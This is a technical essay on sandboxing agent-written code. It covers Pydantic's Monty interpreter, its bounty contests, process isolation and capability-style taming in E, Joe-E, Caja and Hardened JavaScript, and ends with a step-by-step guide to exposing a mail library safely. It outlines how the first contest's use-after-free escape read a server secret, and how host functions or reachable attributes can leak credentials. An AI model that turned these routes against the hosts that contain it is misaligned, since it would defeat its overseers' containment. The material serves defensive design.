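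QuickJS is written in C, which has none of the checks that Rust's compiler makes, so Figma relied on WebAssembly to contain any memory error in it. Monty relies mainly on Rust. The two approaches can be combined. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, ran Monty inside WebAssembly and called the result a sandbox in a sandbox.

### What still has to be correct

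Separate memory protects the host only if Monty manages that memory correctly. Rust normally guarantees this by letting one part of a program change a value only while no other part is using it. Python objects fit this rule badly because they refer to one another in a tangled graph. Even adding one list's items to another means reading from one part of the graph while writing to another.

Rust has built-in ways around the problem that check each access as the program runs. Pydantic evaluated them, found that they were slower and complicated the code, and built its own mechanism with `unsafe` blocks. In an `unsafe` block, the programmer, rather than the compiler, must ensure that memory is used correctly. Pydantic justified these blocks by assuming, among other things, that an object never changes its type after Monty creates it and that Monty runs on a single thread.

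The garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects that a program no longer needs, can break such assumptions. Monty mostly counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. If two lists contain each other, their counts never reach zero, so Monty also has a tracing collector. It starts from a set of objects known to be in use, called roots, follows every reference from them, and frees whatever it doesn't reach. If someone mistakenly leaves an object out of the roots, the collector may free it while the interpreter is still using it.

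The host's message decoder has to withstand a compromised worker. It checks the values in each message and limits how much memory they can take up. A list entry holding Python's `None` takes about 4 bytes in a message but 88 bytes once decoded, so a message of the maximum size, 256 MiB, could otherwise expand to about 5.5 GiB. The decoder tracks this memory as it decodes and stops at 1 GiB, and the host then discards the worker. The limit applies to each worker separately, so twenty compromised workers could together make the host use 20 GiB.

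Monty's file access also runs on the host. When a developer mounts a directory, the host opens it once and resolves every later path relative to that open directory, so that a path containing `..` or a symbolic link can't lead outside it. Pydantic tells reviewers that Monty's security depends mostly on this code and the code that manages Monty's objects. It also depends on every host function being correct, and Pydantic can't review those functions.

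### The Hack Monty contests

Pydantic tested the interpreter by inviting people to attack it. In Hack Monty, entrants sent programs to a public server and tried to read a secret from a file or an environment variable. The first round began in April 2026 with a $5,000 bounty. It drew almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 network addresses and led to 65 submissions. Within 48 hours, Owen Kwan of Veria Labs had run his own code on the server and read the environment variable.

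The attack combined two mistakes. The collector's roots were missing an object that an operation was still using, so the collector freed it. Agent code could then put a different object, with contents the attacker chose, in its place, and the `unsafe` code used the replacement as if it were the original. This is a use-after-free, a kind of fault that attackers have long used to run their own machine code. Pydantic had documented the assumptions behind the `unsafe` blocks and tested them with Miri, a tool that looks for this kind of error, but had not considered that a faulty collector could violate them. Pydantic believes that without the `unsafe` code, the missing root would probably have caused only a crash.

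Version 0.0.16 treats every object that the `unsafe` code depends on as a root. Pydantic also re-audited the remaining `unsafe` blocks. In the post-mortem, it acknowledged that the collector's design still allowed someone to forget a root, and said it was looking for a way to fix that.

Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a security company, received $300 for a weakness in the virtual file system that the contest server had attached to the interpreter. Pydantic traced the weakness to a badly designed interface that the interface's own author had misused. The only other paid finding was in the interpreter itself.

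Pydantic presented the single escape among more than a million attacks as evidence of Monty's good design. The number of attacks is weak support for that, since a script can send thousands of requests that test almost nothing. It is more informative that a small group of motivated people found a way to take over a new interpreter in 48 hours, even though its makers had used a memory-safe language and followed good practice in their unsafe code.

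The second round started at the end of May and offered $10,000, funded jointly by Pydantic, Hugging Face and Prefect, whose software runs Monty. Entrants could start from the published post-mortem. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped or read either secret, though entrants reported crashes and problems with resource limits. This result is better evidence for Monty than the first round's was against it, because the second round lasted longer, offered more money and came after the obvious fault was gone.

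But it applies only to the interpreter as it was that summer. Monty has since gained many more Python features, including `eval` and `exec`, which run inside Monty under the same restrictions as the rest of the program. Each feature adds code that has to be correct. The contest also couldn't test other people's bindings.

Round three ran in August with a bounty of up to $20,000. Pydantic also offered to pay for escapes from a mounted directory and for crashes of the server itself. *Agent Sandboxes*, which advertises a hosted version of Monty, gives the dates of the round but no result. Pydantic had planned to publish a stable first version afterwards. By November 24 Monty had reached version 1.7.0, the latest release listed by Pydantic (2026), with the status "Production/Stable". This suggests, but does not establish, that the third round found nothing Pydantic thought serious enough to delay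 the release. A continuous bounty programme has since replaced the rounds.

### From one process to many

At the time of the first contest, Monty ran inside the application's process. Pydantic quotes Prefect on the consequence: "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise." Over the summer, Pydantic moved the interpreter into separate worker processes. The application keeps a pool of workers and assigns one to each session of agent code. Monty's Python and JavaScript packages now run it only this way, but a Rust program can still embed the interpreter directly.

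The most immediate benefit is that a crash kills only the worker. Pydantic says no Monty process can be fully crash-proof against hostile input, because a program may exhaust the stack or cause a memory allocation to fail in a way that Rust can't recover from. The host can also kill and replace a worker that runs past its time limit. After a time or memory limit stops a program, the developer should discard the session, since Pydantic no longer guarantees that the objects in it are intact.

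Applications often keep passwords and access tokens in environment variables, and the winner of the first contest read the secret from one. Workers now start with an empty environment, so the same attack would find no secret in the worker's own environment.

A local worker has no container, system-call filter or virtual machine around it, so an attacker who runs machine code in it can presumably do whatever the operating system allows the worker's account to do. If that account can read a configuration file containing the database password, so can the attacker. Pydantic also reuses each worker for 1,000 sessions by default, so a compromised worker could spy on later sessions. Pydantic recommends one session per worker when an application's users don't trust each other.

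A remote worker offers stronger protection, because an attacker who escapes Monty then reaches the machine that runs it and not the one that runs the application. However, the developer has to know which interpreter the worker runs, because Pydantic's protocol for remote workers also works with ordinary CPython, which has none of Monty's restrictions and depends entirely on the container or virtual machine around it for isolation.

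The move made Monty slower to start. Pydantic said the earlier design started in single-digit microseconds, and a session now takes most of a millisecond to start. Monty still starts much faster than the alternatives in the measurements in Pydantic's *Monty*.

| Sandbox | Start and run `1 + 1` | Run ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, local worker | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Monty, Pydantic's commercial server | 1.70 ms | 4.90 ms |
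| Python in WebAssembly (WASI) | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container, local | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Remote sandboxing service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

Docker packages a program with its own restricted view of the operating system, and Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly. Neither column compares the systems under quite the same conditions. In the first, Monty takes its worker from an existing pool while the others start from nothing, and a developer who kept containers ready would narrow the gap. In the second, Monty keeps its state between commands and runs each command once, while the others rerun all the earlier commands with each new one, so ten commands take 55 executions.

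The difference may also matter less than it seems from the table. In Pydantic's weather example, an agent that wrote one program took 9.1 seconds, presumably spent almost entirely waiting for the model. Starting a container and running ten commands in it would have added about a tenth to that time. The stronger argument for a light interpreter is that hundreds of sessions fit on one machine, since a worker can need as little as 2 MB of memory before it runs anything.

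Developers can have both speed and a container. Pydantic's commercial server is a container image with a pool of workers inside, and it starts a session in 1.7 milliseconds.

### Host functions run outside the container

Suppose a developer puts Monty in a container on a separate machine, with no network access except the connection to the application, and binds a host function `read_file(path)`. Agent code calls it with the path of the application's credentials file. The worker sends the request over the one connection the container has to leave open. The application reads the file with its own authority and sends the contents back. Agent code now has the credentials, even though the interpreter, the worker and the container all worked correctly.

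| Fault | Worker process alone | Container or separate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter crashes | Worker dies; application continues | Worker dies; application continues |
| Attacker takes over the interpreter | Attacker gets what the worker's account can reach | Attacker gets what the container or machine can reach |
| Host function reads any path it receives | No protection | No protection |
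| Host function fetches any address it receives | No protection | No protection |

In the hosted version, Pydantic runs the workers on its own infrastructure, but the tools still run in the customer's application, with access to its network and secrets. Files in mounted directories also stay on the application's disk, even when the worker is on another machine, and agent code can change them there if the directory is mounted for writing.

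An attacker who breaks Monty inside a good container takes over an empty, isolated worker. This adds little beyond the chance to send malformed messages to the decoder, because agent code can already call every host function with any arguments it can construct. Most of the remaining danger is in calls that the host accepts as valid.

Monty's time and memory limits don't cover host functions either. Its execution clock pauses while a host function runs, and its memory limit covers only the worker. A program can use the application's memory by asking a host function to build an enormous table. It can also keep the application busy for a long time by repeatedly calling a slow function, while using almost none of its own time allowance. Monty can stop the repeated calls by capping the number of times a program suspends, but each host function needs its own limits on how much work a single call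 can cause.

Moving the host functions into the container too would restrict them, but they would then need their credentials there. Hugging Face's workaround had this problem with its access token. It usually makes more sense to leave the functions outside and limit what each one can access. A function that looks up orders can use a database account that can read only the orders table, so even a badly written query can't return the customers' passwords.

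## How E, Joe-E and Caja tamed existing libraries

A database account that can read only one table is a safe binding because an administrator limited its access. Most libraries give callers much more access. Their developers assumed that every caller already had the full authority of the process, so they saw no harm in a constructor that opens any file by name, or in a method that gives a caller holding one object access to everything around it.

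The designers of object-capability languages met this problem long before models wrote programs. A language whose programs start with no authority is of little use without libraries for files, dates and text. Rewriting all of Java's or the browser's libraries would have taken too much work, so the designers tamed the existing ones. Taming means deciding which members of each class (its constructors, methods and fields) restricted code may use, and hiding or replacing the rest.

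### Java classes in E and Joe-E

E, the language that Miller's thesis describes, runs on the Java virtual machine, and its programs can call Java classes. E's developers kept a taming database that recorded which members of those classes E code could use.

Miller claims only that taming gives "some confidence, under some circumstances" that a module keeps to its proper authority. Taming also doesn't divide authority within a library. If an application gives a tamed mail library the right to send mail, every function in the library can use that right, including those that have nothing to do with sending. A programmer writing new E code can divide authority among individual objects, but taming can't do that for existing code.

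Joe-E is a subset of Java with a fuller account of its criteria. A Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that passes a verifier, and the verifier rejects source code that mentions any class, constructor, method or field outside the tamed list. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, start from what an object is supposed to stand for. A `File` object should give access to one file or, if it represents a directory, to everything inside that directory, and to nothing else. Java's own `File` class has at least three members that break this rule:

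- `File(String path)` turns any path into an object that can read, write or delete the file. The caller needs no reference to begin with, so the constructor is a source of ambient authority. Joe-E hides it.
- `getParentFile()` leads from a file to the directory that holds it. Code with a single file can repeat the call until it reaches the root, and then it has the whole file system. Joe-E hides this too.
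- `File(File dir, String child)` finds a named file inside a directory that the caller already holds, which is how a capability system ought to work. But if `dir` is null, Java treats `child` as an absolute path. Joe-E hides the constructor and supplies a wrapper that refuses null before calling it.

The null case is the one that people who write bindings are most likely to miss. A reviewer who tried the constructor on a few real directories would have approved it, because the hole is in documented behaviour that ordinary callers never use. The wrapper is written in unrestricted Java, so it too is part of the trusted computing base.

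Java's static fields raised a different problem because they belong to classes, not objects, so code can read them without being given a reference. If a static field holds something that can change, two pieces of untrusted code can use it to pass messages, or one can corrupt data that the other depends on. Joe-E therefore requires every static field to be fixed and deeply immutable, meaning that neither its value nor anything the value refers to can change. This rule allows a table of constants but not a shared cache, and Python's module-level variables would often break it.

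References can also escape through errors. Suppose a host function passes its database connection to a driver, and the driver raises an exception that stores the connection. If the host function doesn't catch the exception, agent code can catch it and get the connection from it. A reviewer who reads only the host function can't see this. Joe-E requires all exceptions to be immutable, so they can't carry such a reference, and it hides the Java method that rewrites an exception's stack trace.

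Joe-E goes further and stops programs from catching serious errors, such as running out of memory. Otherwise, an attacker could use up nearly all the memory or stack before calling an object, so that the object fails halfway through an update, and then exploit its inconsistent state. Joe-E also bans `finally` blocks because they run even after such an error. Python programs can normally catch the equivalent errors, so an interpreter that shares its stack with host functions may be vulnerable to the same attack.

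Some calls never appear by name in the source. When a Java program joins a string to an object, the compiler inserts a call to the object's `toString` method. Joe-E's verifier has to predict where the compiler will insert these calls and check each one against the list. Python's `with` and `+=` also call methods implicitly, so those calls need the same check.

Emily applied similar rules to OCaml, a language with strict compile-time types. Emily modules can't import the system modules that provide input and output, and they can't define top-level variables that hold changeable state. *Emily 0.41*, a port to OS X and Linux, cites *How Emily Tamed the Caml*, a 2006 Hewlett-Packard report by Marc Stiegler and Mark Miller, as the description of the language.

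### How Caja rewrote JavaScript

Google's Caja had a harder task than Joe-E because it tried to accept code that people were already writing. Web applications displayed email, documents and small widgets from third parties, and most removed every script first for safety. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) proposed running those scripts inside the application's own page, with access only to the objects the page gave them. The third-party script is the guest code, and the page is the host.

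Caja first rejects programs that use certain features, such as the `with` statement, which makes it hard to tell what a name refers to. It then rewrites everything it has accepted. Each name that the guest didn't define becomes a lookup on an object called `IMPORTS`, which the host fills, and each property read becomes a call to Caja's own library. The line `var city = box.title;` comes out roughly as:

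```
var city = readPub(readPub(IMPORTS, "box"), "title");
```

The function `readPub` makes the taming decision every time the program runs the line:

1. If the property's name ends in an underscore, return `undefined`. Caja treats such names as private.
2. If somebody has marked this property of this object as readable, read it.
3. If the object is a plain record or array and holds the property itself, read it, and mark it as readable to save time later.
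4. Otherwise return `undefined`.

The last step makes this an allow-list. A browser object is neither a plain record nor an array, so guest code can use only the members that somebody has marked. Caja stores the marks on the objects themselves, under names that end in three underscores, and rejects any guest program that uses a name ending in two or more underscores.

Writing a property works much like reading one, with an added check for whether the object is frozen. Nobody can set, add or delete a frozen object's properties. Ordinary JavaScript had no way to freeze an object in 2008, so anyone who held an object could replace its methods. Freezing is shallow, so a frozen object can still refer to one that changes. Miller and colleagues compare this to a frozen surface over a liquid lake. The objects that all guests share therefore have to be frozen along with every object they refer to,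 directly or indirectly.

JavaScript's keyword `this` caused most of the trouble. It normally refers to the object whose method is running, but JavaScript decides what it refers to at each call. If an object keeps a secret in a private property and also stores a value that the guest supplies, the guest can supply a function that returns the secret from `this`, then call it as a method of the object. Caja sorts functions into constructors, methods and functions that never mention `this`. It lets guests pass the last kind around freely, but ties each method to its object, so that calling the method on anything else fails.

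For new code, the specification recommends Cajita, a smaller language without `this`. Cajita was small enough for people to understand its security properties, and researchers later wrote formal proofs about similar subsets.

The specification also goes through JavaScript's built-in objects one member at a time.

| Built-in | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `eval` and `Function` | Hidden | They turn text into JavaScript that Caja has not rewritten |
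| `constructor` property | Hidden | It lets whoever holds an object make more objects like it |
| Array methods `slice` and `join` | Allowed | They leave the array as it was |
| Array methods `push` and `sort` | Changed for guest code | The built-in versions don't know which arrays Caja has frozen |
| Caught errors | Replaced with frozen records | The `Error` class exposes too much authority |
| `Date` | Allowed, with reservations | It tells any guest the current time |
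| `Math.random` | Allowed, with reservations | A poor generator can reveal how often other code has called it |

Caja had to handle the methods `push` and `sort` specially because they run inside the browser's engine, where Caja inserts no checks. Similarly, a Python tree walker makes no checks inside `sorted` when agent code calls it.

The allow-list also had to handle unannounced additions, because the JavaScript standard let browser makers add properties to the built-in objects. Some browser makers had put `eval` on the object from which nearly all others inherit. Many of these additions don't show up when a program lists an object's properties, so Miller and colleagues had no reliable way to find them, and a deny-list would have failed without anyone noticing.

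The advice Caja's designers gave on host code still holds. They compare a host function in unrestricted JavaScript to a system call, and a safe wrapper around a browser object to a device driver. A host can provide all its services as system calls, but such code has to maintain rules that are easy to get wrong. They recommend limiting unrestricted code to a few drivers and some start-up code, and writing every other service in Caja itself, which limits the damage from a bug in any one service. Most agent hosts today instead implement every tool in unrestricted code.

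### Why one element of a page gives away the rest

A browser represents a page as a tree of objects called nodes, the Document Object Model (DOM). If the host gives a weather widget one node, an empty box to draw in, an ordinary browser lets the widget reach much more than the box.

```
box       --  .parentNode     -->  the element around it, and so on to the root
box       --  .nextSibling    -->  the element beside it
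box       --  .ownerDocument  -->  document
document  --  .cookie         -->  any login cookie that scripts can read
document  --  .defaultView    -->  the page's global object
```

This is the same problem as `getParentFile()`. Mettler and colleagues note that a method that retrieves a node's parent makes every node in a tree carry authority over the whole tree.

Hiding `parentNode` and `ownerDocument` closes only two routes. `getRootNode()` also returns the document. When a user clicks the box, the browser passes the widget an event object, and the event's `view` property leads to the page's global object. A reviewer would need to find every such member on every type of object that the permitted members can return.

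The host has to replace some dangerous members instead of just removing them. Assigning text to a node's `innerHTML`, for example, makes the browser build new elements from it, and the text may contain scripts that Caja never rewrote. Widgets need to add elements, so the host has to offer a replacement that cleans the text first. It also has to replace the method that looks up elements by their identifiers, because the ordinary lookup searches the whole page.

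Caja gave each guest a virtual document in place of the browser's. Every node the guest received was a wrapper around a real one, and its `parentNode` returned another wrapper. The chain ended at the top of the region that the host had set aside, so this region appeared to be the whole page. The guest could still draw and respond to clicks, but it never held a real node. The hard part was ensuring that no member exposed a real node through a return value or a callback argument, and capability programmers already had patterns for this.

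### Attenuation

Attenuation means handing over a weaker object made from a stronger one. A Joe-E program that holds a large directory can pass on one subdirectory, and whoever receives it can't climb back out. Attenuation can also divide an object by what callers may do with it. The function below gives agent code a way to submit orders without letting it read or remove anyone else's:

```python
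def make_submitter(queue):
    def submit(order):
        queue.append(copy_of(order))
    return submit
```

This sketch and the ones that follow assume an interpreter that, unlike ordinary Python, doesn't let agent code look inside a function.

Mettler and colleagues call such a partial interface a facet and think the library's author should supply it. The author already has the queue to work with and can write a facet in a few lines, while a caller who has to write a wrapper will often pass along the whole queue instead. But somebody has to foresee which weaker versions callers will need, and each one adds code to review.

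The queue also needs to copy the agent's order object, because otherwise agent code could change the order after the host had checked it. The same mistake happens when code returns an internal object without copying it. Mettler and colleagues describe a well-known Java flaw in which a class returned its internal list of signers, so any caller could edit the list. Joe-E avoids the copying by using immutable arrays.

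### The caretaker

A reference normally works for as long as its holder keeps it. A caretaker, which David Redell described in 1974, makes that access revocable. The host gives agent code a forwarder and keeps the function that disables the forwarder.

```python
def make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = True
    def forward(method, *args):
        if not enabled:
            raise PermissionError("disabled")
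        return call(target, method, args)
    def disable():
        nonlocal enabled
        enabled = False
    return forward, disable
```

Here `call` checks each method call and rejects any method that the host hasn't listed for that object. Using plain `getattr` instead would undo the taming. A finished version would also give the forwarder the same methods as the target, as E's caretaker does, so that programs could call it just as they would call the target. Miller's *Expressing Security Constraints Using Capabilities* gives a JavaScript version for a single function.

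A caretaker adds only one test and one extra call each time it is used, but it doesn't control access to the objects the target returns. Suppose the host puts a caretaker in front of `files`, and agent code calls `open`. Agent code gets a real open file with no caretaker in front of it, and can keep using that file after the host disables access to `files`. It's worse if one of the target's methods returns the target itself, as methods designed for chaining do, because agent code can then keep using the target directly after the host disables the caretaker. Miller therefore recommends the caretaker only where the host can rely on the target not to give out a reference to itself.

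A host can revoke agent code's access to a target by giving it a forwarder and later switching the forwarder off. The code only ever had permission to use the forwarder, and it keeps that permission after the switch-off, but it loses its authority over the target. Some researchers once argued that capability systems can't revoke access, and Miller replies that they looked only at permissions.

### The membrane

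A membrane is a wrapper that also wraps every object passing through it in either direction. All the wrappers share one switch.

```python
def make_membrane(target):
    enabled = True
    def wrap(value):
        if is_plain_data(value):
            return value
        def forward(method, *args):
            if not enabled:
                raise PermissionError("disabled")
            inside = [wrap(a) for a in args]
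            return wrap(call(value, method, inside))
        return forward
    def disable():
        nonlocal enabled
        enabled = False
    return wrap(target), disable
```

If `files` is behind a membrane, `open` returns a wrapped file, and disabling the membrane cuts off access to both `files` and the opened file. Arguments need wrapping too, because agent code can pass in a callback. The host's side receives a wrapped version of the callback, and if the host calls it with one of its own objects, that object also goes through `wrap` before agent code sees it. Unlike a caretaker, a membrane can therefore keep two sides apart even when both are trying to connect.

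A membrane has more drawbacks than a caretaker. This version creates a new wrapper on every crossing, and Miller concedes that the simple form isn't efficient enough for practical use. It also breaks comparisons. If agent code fetches the same file object twice, it gets two wrappers that don't look equal. If the agent code passes one back, the host receives a wrapper around a wrapper instead of its own object. The usual remedy is a pair of tables that match each original to its wrapper, but the tables must be implemented so that they don't keep every object in memory forever.

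The sketch also fails to wrap exceptions. If `call` raises one, the exception crosses the membrane with any references it holds. A working membrane has to catch exceptions and wrap or copy them.

Plain data crosses the boundary unwrapped, since nobody can take back text that a program has already read. The test for plain data has to be strict, because a list that contains a live object isn't plain data.

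While a membrane is switched on, it also doesn't limit what agent code can do. If the file object's list of permitted methods includes deletion, agent code can still delete a wrapped file. The host has to add a policy, for instance by refusing certain methods on certain types as calls come through. The membrane ensures that no call avoids the check.

Strict compile-time types can prevent this pattern. Miller thought this membrane was impossible to write in OCaml or Emily because `forward` has to accept any method of any object. Java allows it through reflection, and Joe-E later supplied safe wrappers for the Java features involved.

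### What taming cost its practitioners

Taming a library was slow, and a single mistake could undo the work. A security review of the DarpaBrowser, an experimental browser written in E, found that E's taming database had allowed several methods by mistake. Mettler and colleagues tried to be more cautious, enabling a method only after checking it and leaving out anything doubtful. They still thought they might have enabled something unsafe, and said the difficulty of taming was a substantial weakness of their approach. They wanted tools to check or automate the decisions.

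Cautious taming left Joe-E programmers with a small part of Java's library. Developers could add classes to the taming database themselves, but Mettler and colleagues describe this as a high-risk job for people who know the pitfalls. Many developers who needed another class presumably didn't know them.

A taming database also goes out of date because the library it describes keeps changing. An allow-list hides new members until somebody approves them, but it does not detect when an approved member changes its behaviour or when a new version of the library lets an approved method accept a new kind of argument.

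The main loss was compatibility with existing code. Mettler and colleagues never meant Joe-E to run existing Java programs, and they expected most to fail the verifier. They ported one HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines and built a web server with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. They didn't find the restrictions a serious problem, but they had designed the language, and they still wrote roughly a quarter of the server in ordinary Java.

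Caja tried to keep old programs working and, where it couldn't, mostly aimed to fail visibly. The specification lists the exceptions, where a program keeps running but behaves differently. Reading an undefined variable gives `undefined` instead of an error. In ordinary JavaScript, two points made by the same constructor share one `getX` method, but under Caja comparing their `getX` methods gives false. A caught error is not the object the program threw. Each difference is small, but a large library probably relies on the ordinary behavior in several of these cases.

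The browser was the larger burden. A virtual document has to support every new kind of element, event and style that browsers add, or pages stop working, and each addition could expose the real page. Caja's design may have been sound, but it needed a permanent staff to maintain it. Google archived Caja in January 2021, acknowledging that nobody had kept it up to date with web security research and that people had reported several vulnerabilities.

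### What JavaScript took over

Much of Caja's rewriting made up for things that JavaScript lacked. ECMAScript 5, the 2009 version of the language standard, supplied several of them directly, partly through strict mode, a set of stricter rules that a program can switch on.

| Problem in 2008 | Caja's remedy | Later remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who holds an object can change it | A mark that rewritten code checks at every write | `Object.freeze` in ECMAScript 5 |
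| In a plain function call, `this` can mean the global object | Sorting functions and checking calls | Strict mode leaves `this` undefined |
| `with` obscures what names mean | Rejecting the program | Strict mode rejects it too |
| Writing to a read-only property fails silently | Raising an error where practical | Strict mode raises an error |
| All code shares changeable built-in objects | Checks in rewritten code | A start-up script freezes them before guest code runs |
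| Undefined names lead to the global object | Rewriting them as lookups on `IMPORTS` | A separate global object for each guest |

The start-up script and the separate global objects come from Secure ECMAScript, or SES, a successor to Caja that runs on ordinary engines. Miller's 2010 *From E To ECMAScript And Back Again* reports that Caja needed a complex translator on a server and slowed programs down. SES instead used a compressed download of about 3 kilobytes to prepare the page in the user's browser, and it added no overhead as programs ran. Miller ranked JavaScript under the new standard among the easiest object-oriented languages to secure.

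SES is now called Hardened JavaScript. It is a library that the host loads before any other code, and the open-source project Endo maintains it. Its function `lockdown` removes every property of the built-in objects that isn't on an allow-list and freezes the rest. Another function, `harden`, freezes an object and everything reachable from it by reading properties, which covers most of the mutable state that freezing the object alone would miss. A `Compartment` runs guest code with its own global object, which holds only what the host puts there. Unlike in Caja, guests don't get the clock or random numbers by default. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses the library to run extensions from other developers.

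Some compatibility problems remain. In ordinary JavaScript, once a built-in object is frozen, assignments such as `point.toString = ...` fail on objects that inherit from it. Older libraries often make such assignments, so `lockdown` includes a workaround for the most common cases.

Hardened JavaScript also omits Caja's virtual document, the part that was hardest to maintain. It tames only the objects that belong to the language, so a host that wants to give guests part of a page, a directory or a customer database still has to decide which members to expose.

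## Exposing a tool library step by step

A developer can write bindings for an existing library in seven steps:

1. List what the task needs.
2. List the library's members and what each one returns.
3. Choose a form for each member the task needs: a plain function, a copied record, a policy wrapper or a handle.
4. Validate the arguments.
5. Decide what happens to results that are themselves host objects.
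6. Keep credentials on the host's side.
7. Write the type stubs, the declarations that tell the model which functions exist.

Suppose a shop wants an agent to draft replies to customers' emailed questions. An employee will check and send each reply. The shop already uses a Python mail library. The library's hypothetical `MailClient` class has twelve public methods and a `session` attribute, which holds the connection to the mail server and the access token.

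### What the task needs

The agent has to find messages about an order, read them and save a reply as a draft. That takes three of the twelve methods: `search`, `read` and `draft`.

The developer should also write down how much of each method the task needs. The agent only answers messages in the Support folder and replies only to their senders, but the library's `search` covers every folder, including the owner's letters to an accountant and password-reset emails from other websites. Its `draft` accepts any recipient. Unless the developer records these limits now, the bindings will probably end up as broad as the library.

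### What the library offers

| Members of `MailClient` | Return value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | List of `Message` objects | Finds mail in any folder |
| `read` | `Message` | Fetches one message by its number |
| `draft` | `Draft` | Saves an unsent message to any recipient |
| `send`, `reply`, `set_auto_reply` | Text or nothing | Send mail in the shop's name |
| `delete`, `move` | Nothing | Remove or hide mail |
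| `list_folders`, `list_contacts` | Lists of text | Reveal names and addresses |
| `save_attachment`, `export` | Text or nothing | Write files anywhere the host can |
| `session` (attribute) | `Session` | Gives access to the connection and token |

The inventory must also cover the classes of the objects that these members return. A `Message` has the methods `delete` and `reply`, and a `client` attribute that points back to the mail client. A `Draft` has `send` and `discard`. A `Session` has `get`, `post` and `close`, and its `token` attribute contains the access token.

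If the developer binds the whole client in an interpreter that lets agent code read any public attribute, that code can call 12 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 19 methods, while the task needs only three. `session.post` alone can send the mail server any request the token permits, so the difference in access is larger than these counts suggest.

The `client` attribute is the easiest entry to overlook. Even if a developer hides nine methods and `session` on the client, agent code can still reach them all, because the first message that `search` returns has a `client` attribute that refers to the original client. Documentation often omits such attributes and inherited methods, but calling `dir()` on a real client, message and draft finds most of them.

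### Four forms for a binding

| Form | What agent code holds | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain function | A name it can call | The host can check the arguments | Someone has to write each function |
| Copied record | Data | The result is small and needn't stay current | The copy goes out of date |
| Policy wrapper | A stand-in for one host object | Many of the object's members are harmless | Permitted methods accept any arguments |
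| Handle | A token that the host looks up | The object must stay alive between calls | The host has to check each token and clean up |

A single binding can combine these. For the shop, `search` can be a plain function that returns copied records, each with a handle for one message. `read` and `draft` can be plain functions that take such a handle.

Copied records need their own allow-list. In Cloudflare's system for calls between separately running programs, a class instance exposes only what its class declares, not the properties stored on the instance. But Cloudflare's *Visibility and Security Model* notes that plain objects are copied across with all their own properties. A Python function that copies every field of a message would likewise pass them all on, including any that a later version of the library adds. The developer should instead name each field to copy.

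### Monty's policy wrappers

Monty rejects unwrapped host objects. The developer has to wrap an instance in `ClassInstance`, or a class in `ClassType`, and specify which names agent code may use.

| Setting | What it permits | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `eager_attrs` | Monty copies these attributes in along with the object | Nothing |
| `lazy_attrs` | Agent code can fetch these attributes from the host when it reads them | Nothing |
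| `allowed_methods` | Agent code can call these methods on the real object | Nothing |
| `init` (classes only) | Agent code can construct new instances | No |
| `instance_eager_attrs`, `instance_lazy_attrs`, `instance_allowed_methods` (classes only) | The same three permissions, for instances that agent code constructs | Nothing |

An eager attribute is a snapshot, so it doesn't reflect later changes on the host. A lazy attribute is always current, but each read suspends the program and runs host code. If the attribute is a property that queries a database, a loop that reads it a thousand times makes a thousand queries.

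When agent code reads an attribute that isn't on any list, it gets the same error Python raises for an attribute that doesn't exist. In Pydantic's example, a configuration object holds a retry count and an API key, but the wrapper lists only the retry count, so a program that reads `api_key` gets this error. Unless the developer overrides the method that supplies type hints, though, a program can request them for a class in a `ClassType`, and they may name the hidden fields.

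Each list takes either explicit names or the word `'all'`. With `'all'`, Monty skips names that begin with an underscore, and for methods it includes only functions that the class or its parents define. An explicit list of methods has no such filter. According to Pydantic's *Classes*, Monty calls whatever the object has under a listed name.

Agent code can only call a permitted method. If it writes `reader = mail.read` to use the method later, Monty raises an error. If the developer also adds `read` to `lazy_attrs`, agent code instead receives a placeholder that isn't tied to the mail client. Calling it runs whichever host function the developer has listed under the name `read`.

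Letting agent code construct objects needs particular caution, as Java's `File(String path)` and Python's `rexec` showed. If `MailClient` takes a server address, then setting `init` for it lets agent code connect the host to any server. Only the host stores this setting, and it checks the setting at every request to construct an object, so an attacker who has taken over the worker can't switch it on. Apart from constructing objects, agent code can call only class methods and static methods on a wrapped class. Pydantic excludes instance methods there because agent code could pass any value as `self`.

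Monty doesn't automatically wrap host objects returned by a wrapped object's methods, and by default they fail to convert. The developer can supply a hook, `convert_value`, which receives each value on its way to agent code and can wrap it, replace it or remove part of it. This creates a membrane in which the developer chooses a policy for each type. In Pydantic's example, a wallet's `pay` method returns a new wallet with the remaining balance. The hook wraps each new wallet the same way, so a program can pay 30 and then 20 from a wallet of 100 in one chained expression and read a balance of 50.

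For the mail client, a wrapper with a hook looks like this:

```python
def wrap_message(message):
    return ClassInstance(message,
                         eager_attrs={"sender", "subject"},
                         lazy_attrs={"body"})

class MailWrapper(ClassInstance):
    def convert_value(self, /, name, value):
        if isinstance(value, list):
            return [wrap_message(m) for m in value]
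        if isinstance(value, Message):
            return wrap_message(value)
        if isinstance(value, Draft):
            return value.id
        return value

mail = MailWrapper(client, allowed_methods={"search", "read", "draft"})
```

Agent code can now call three methods and never sees `session`, `message.client` or `draft.send`.

The conversion rule doesn't replace the list of methods. If the developer writes `allowed_methods='all'` and no hook, `search` and `read` fail because they return messages, but `send`, `delete` and `export` work because they return text or nothing. Agent code also gets an error from `draft`, but only after the client has saved the draft, because the host has to run the method before it has a result to convert. An agent that tries again saves a second draft.

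Wrapped results also use the host's memory, because the host keeps every wrapper until the session ends. A cap on suspensions limits how much memory they use too.

### Rebuilding an object or keeping it

Pydantic's first long article about Monty included bindings for two libraries that an agent used to collect prices from websites. The bindings predate the policy wrappers, and the two sets handle returned objects in opposite ways.

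BeautifulSoup parses and searches HTML. Pydantic's binding for it returns a `Tag` record with an element's name, attributes, text and HTML. When agent code calls `find` on the record, the host parses that HTML again, searches it and returns a new record. No BeautifulSoup object leaves the host, and the host keeps nothing between calls.

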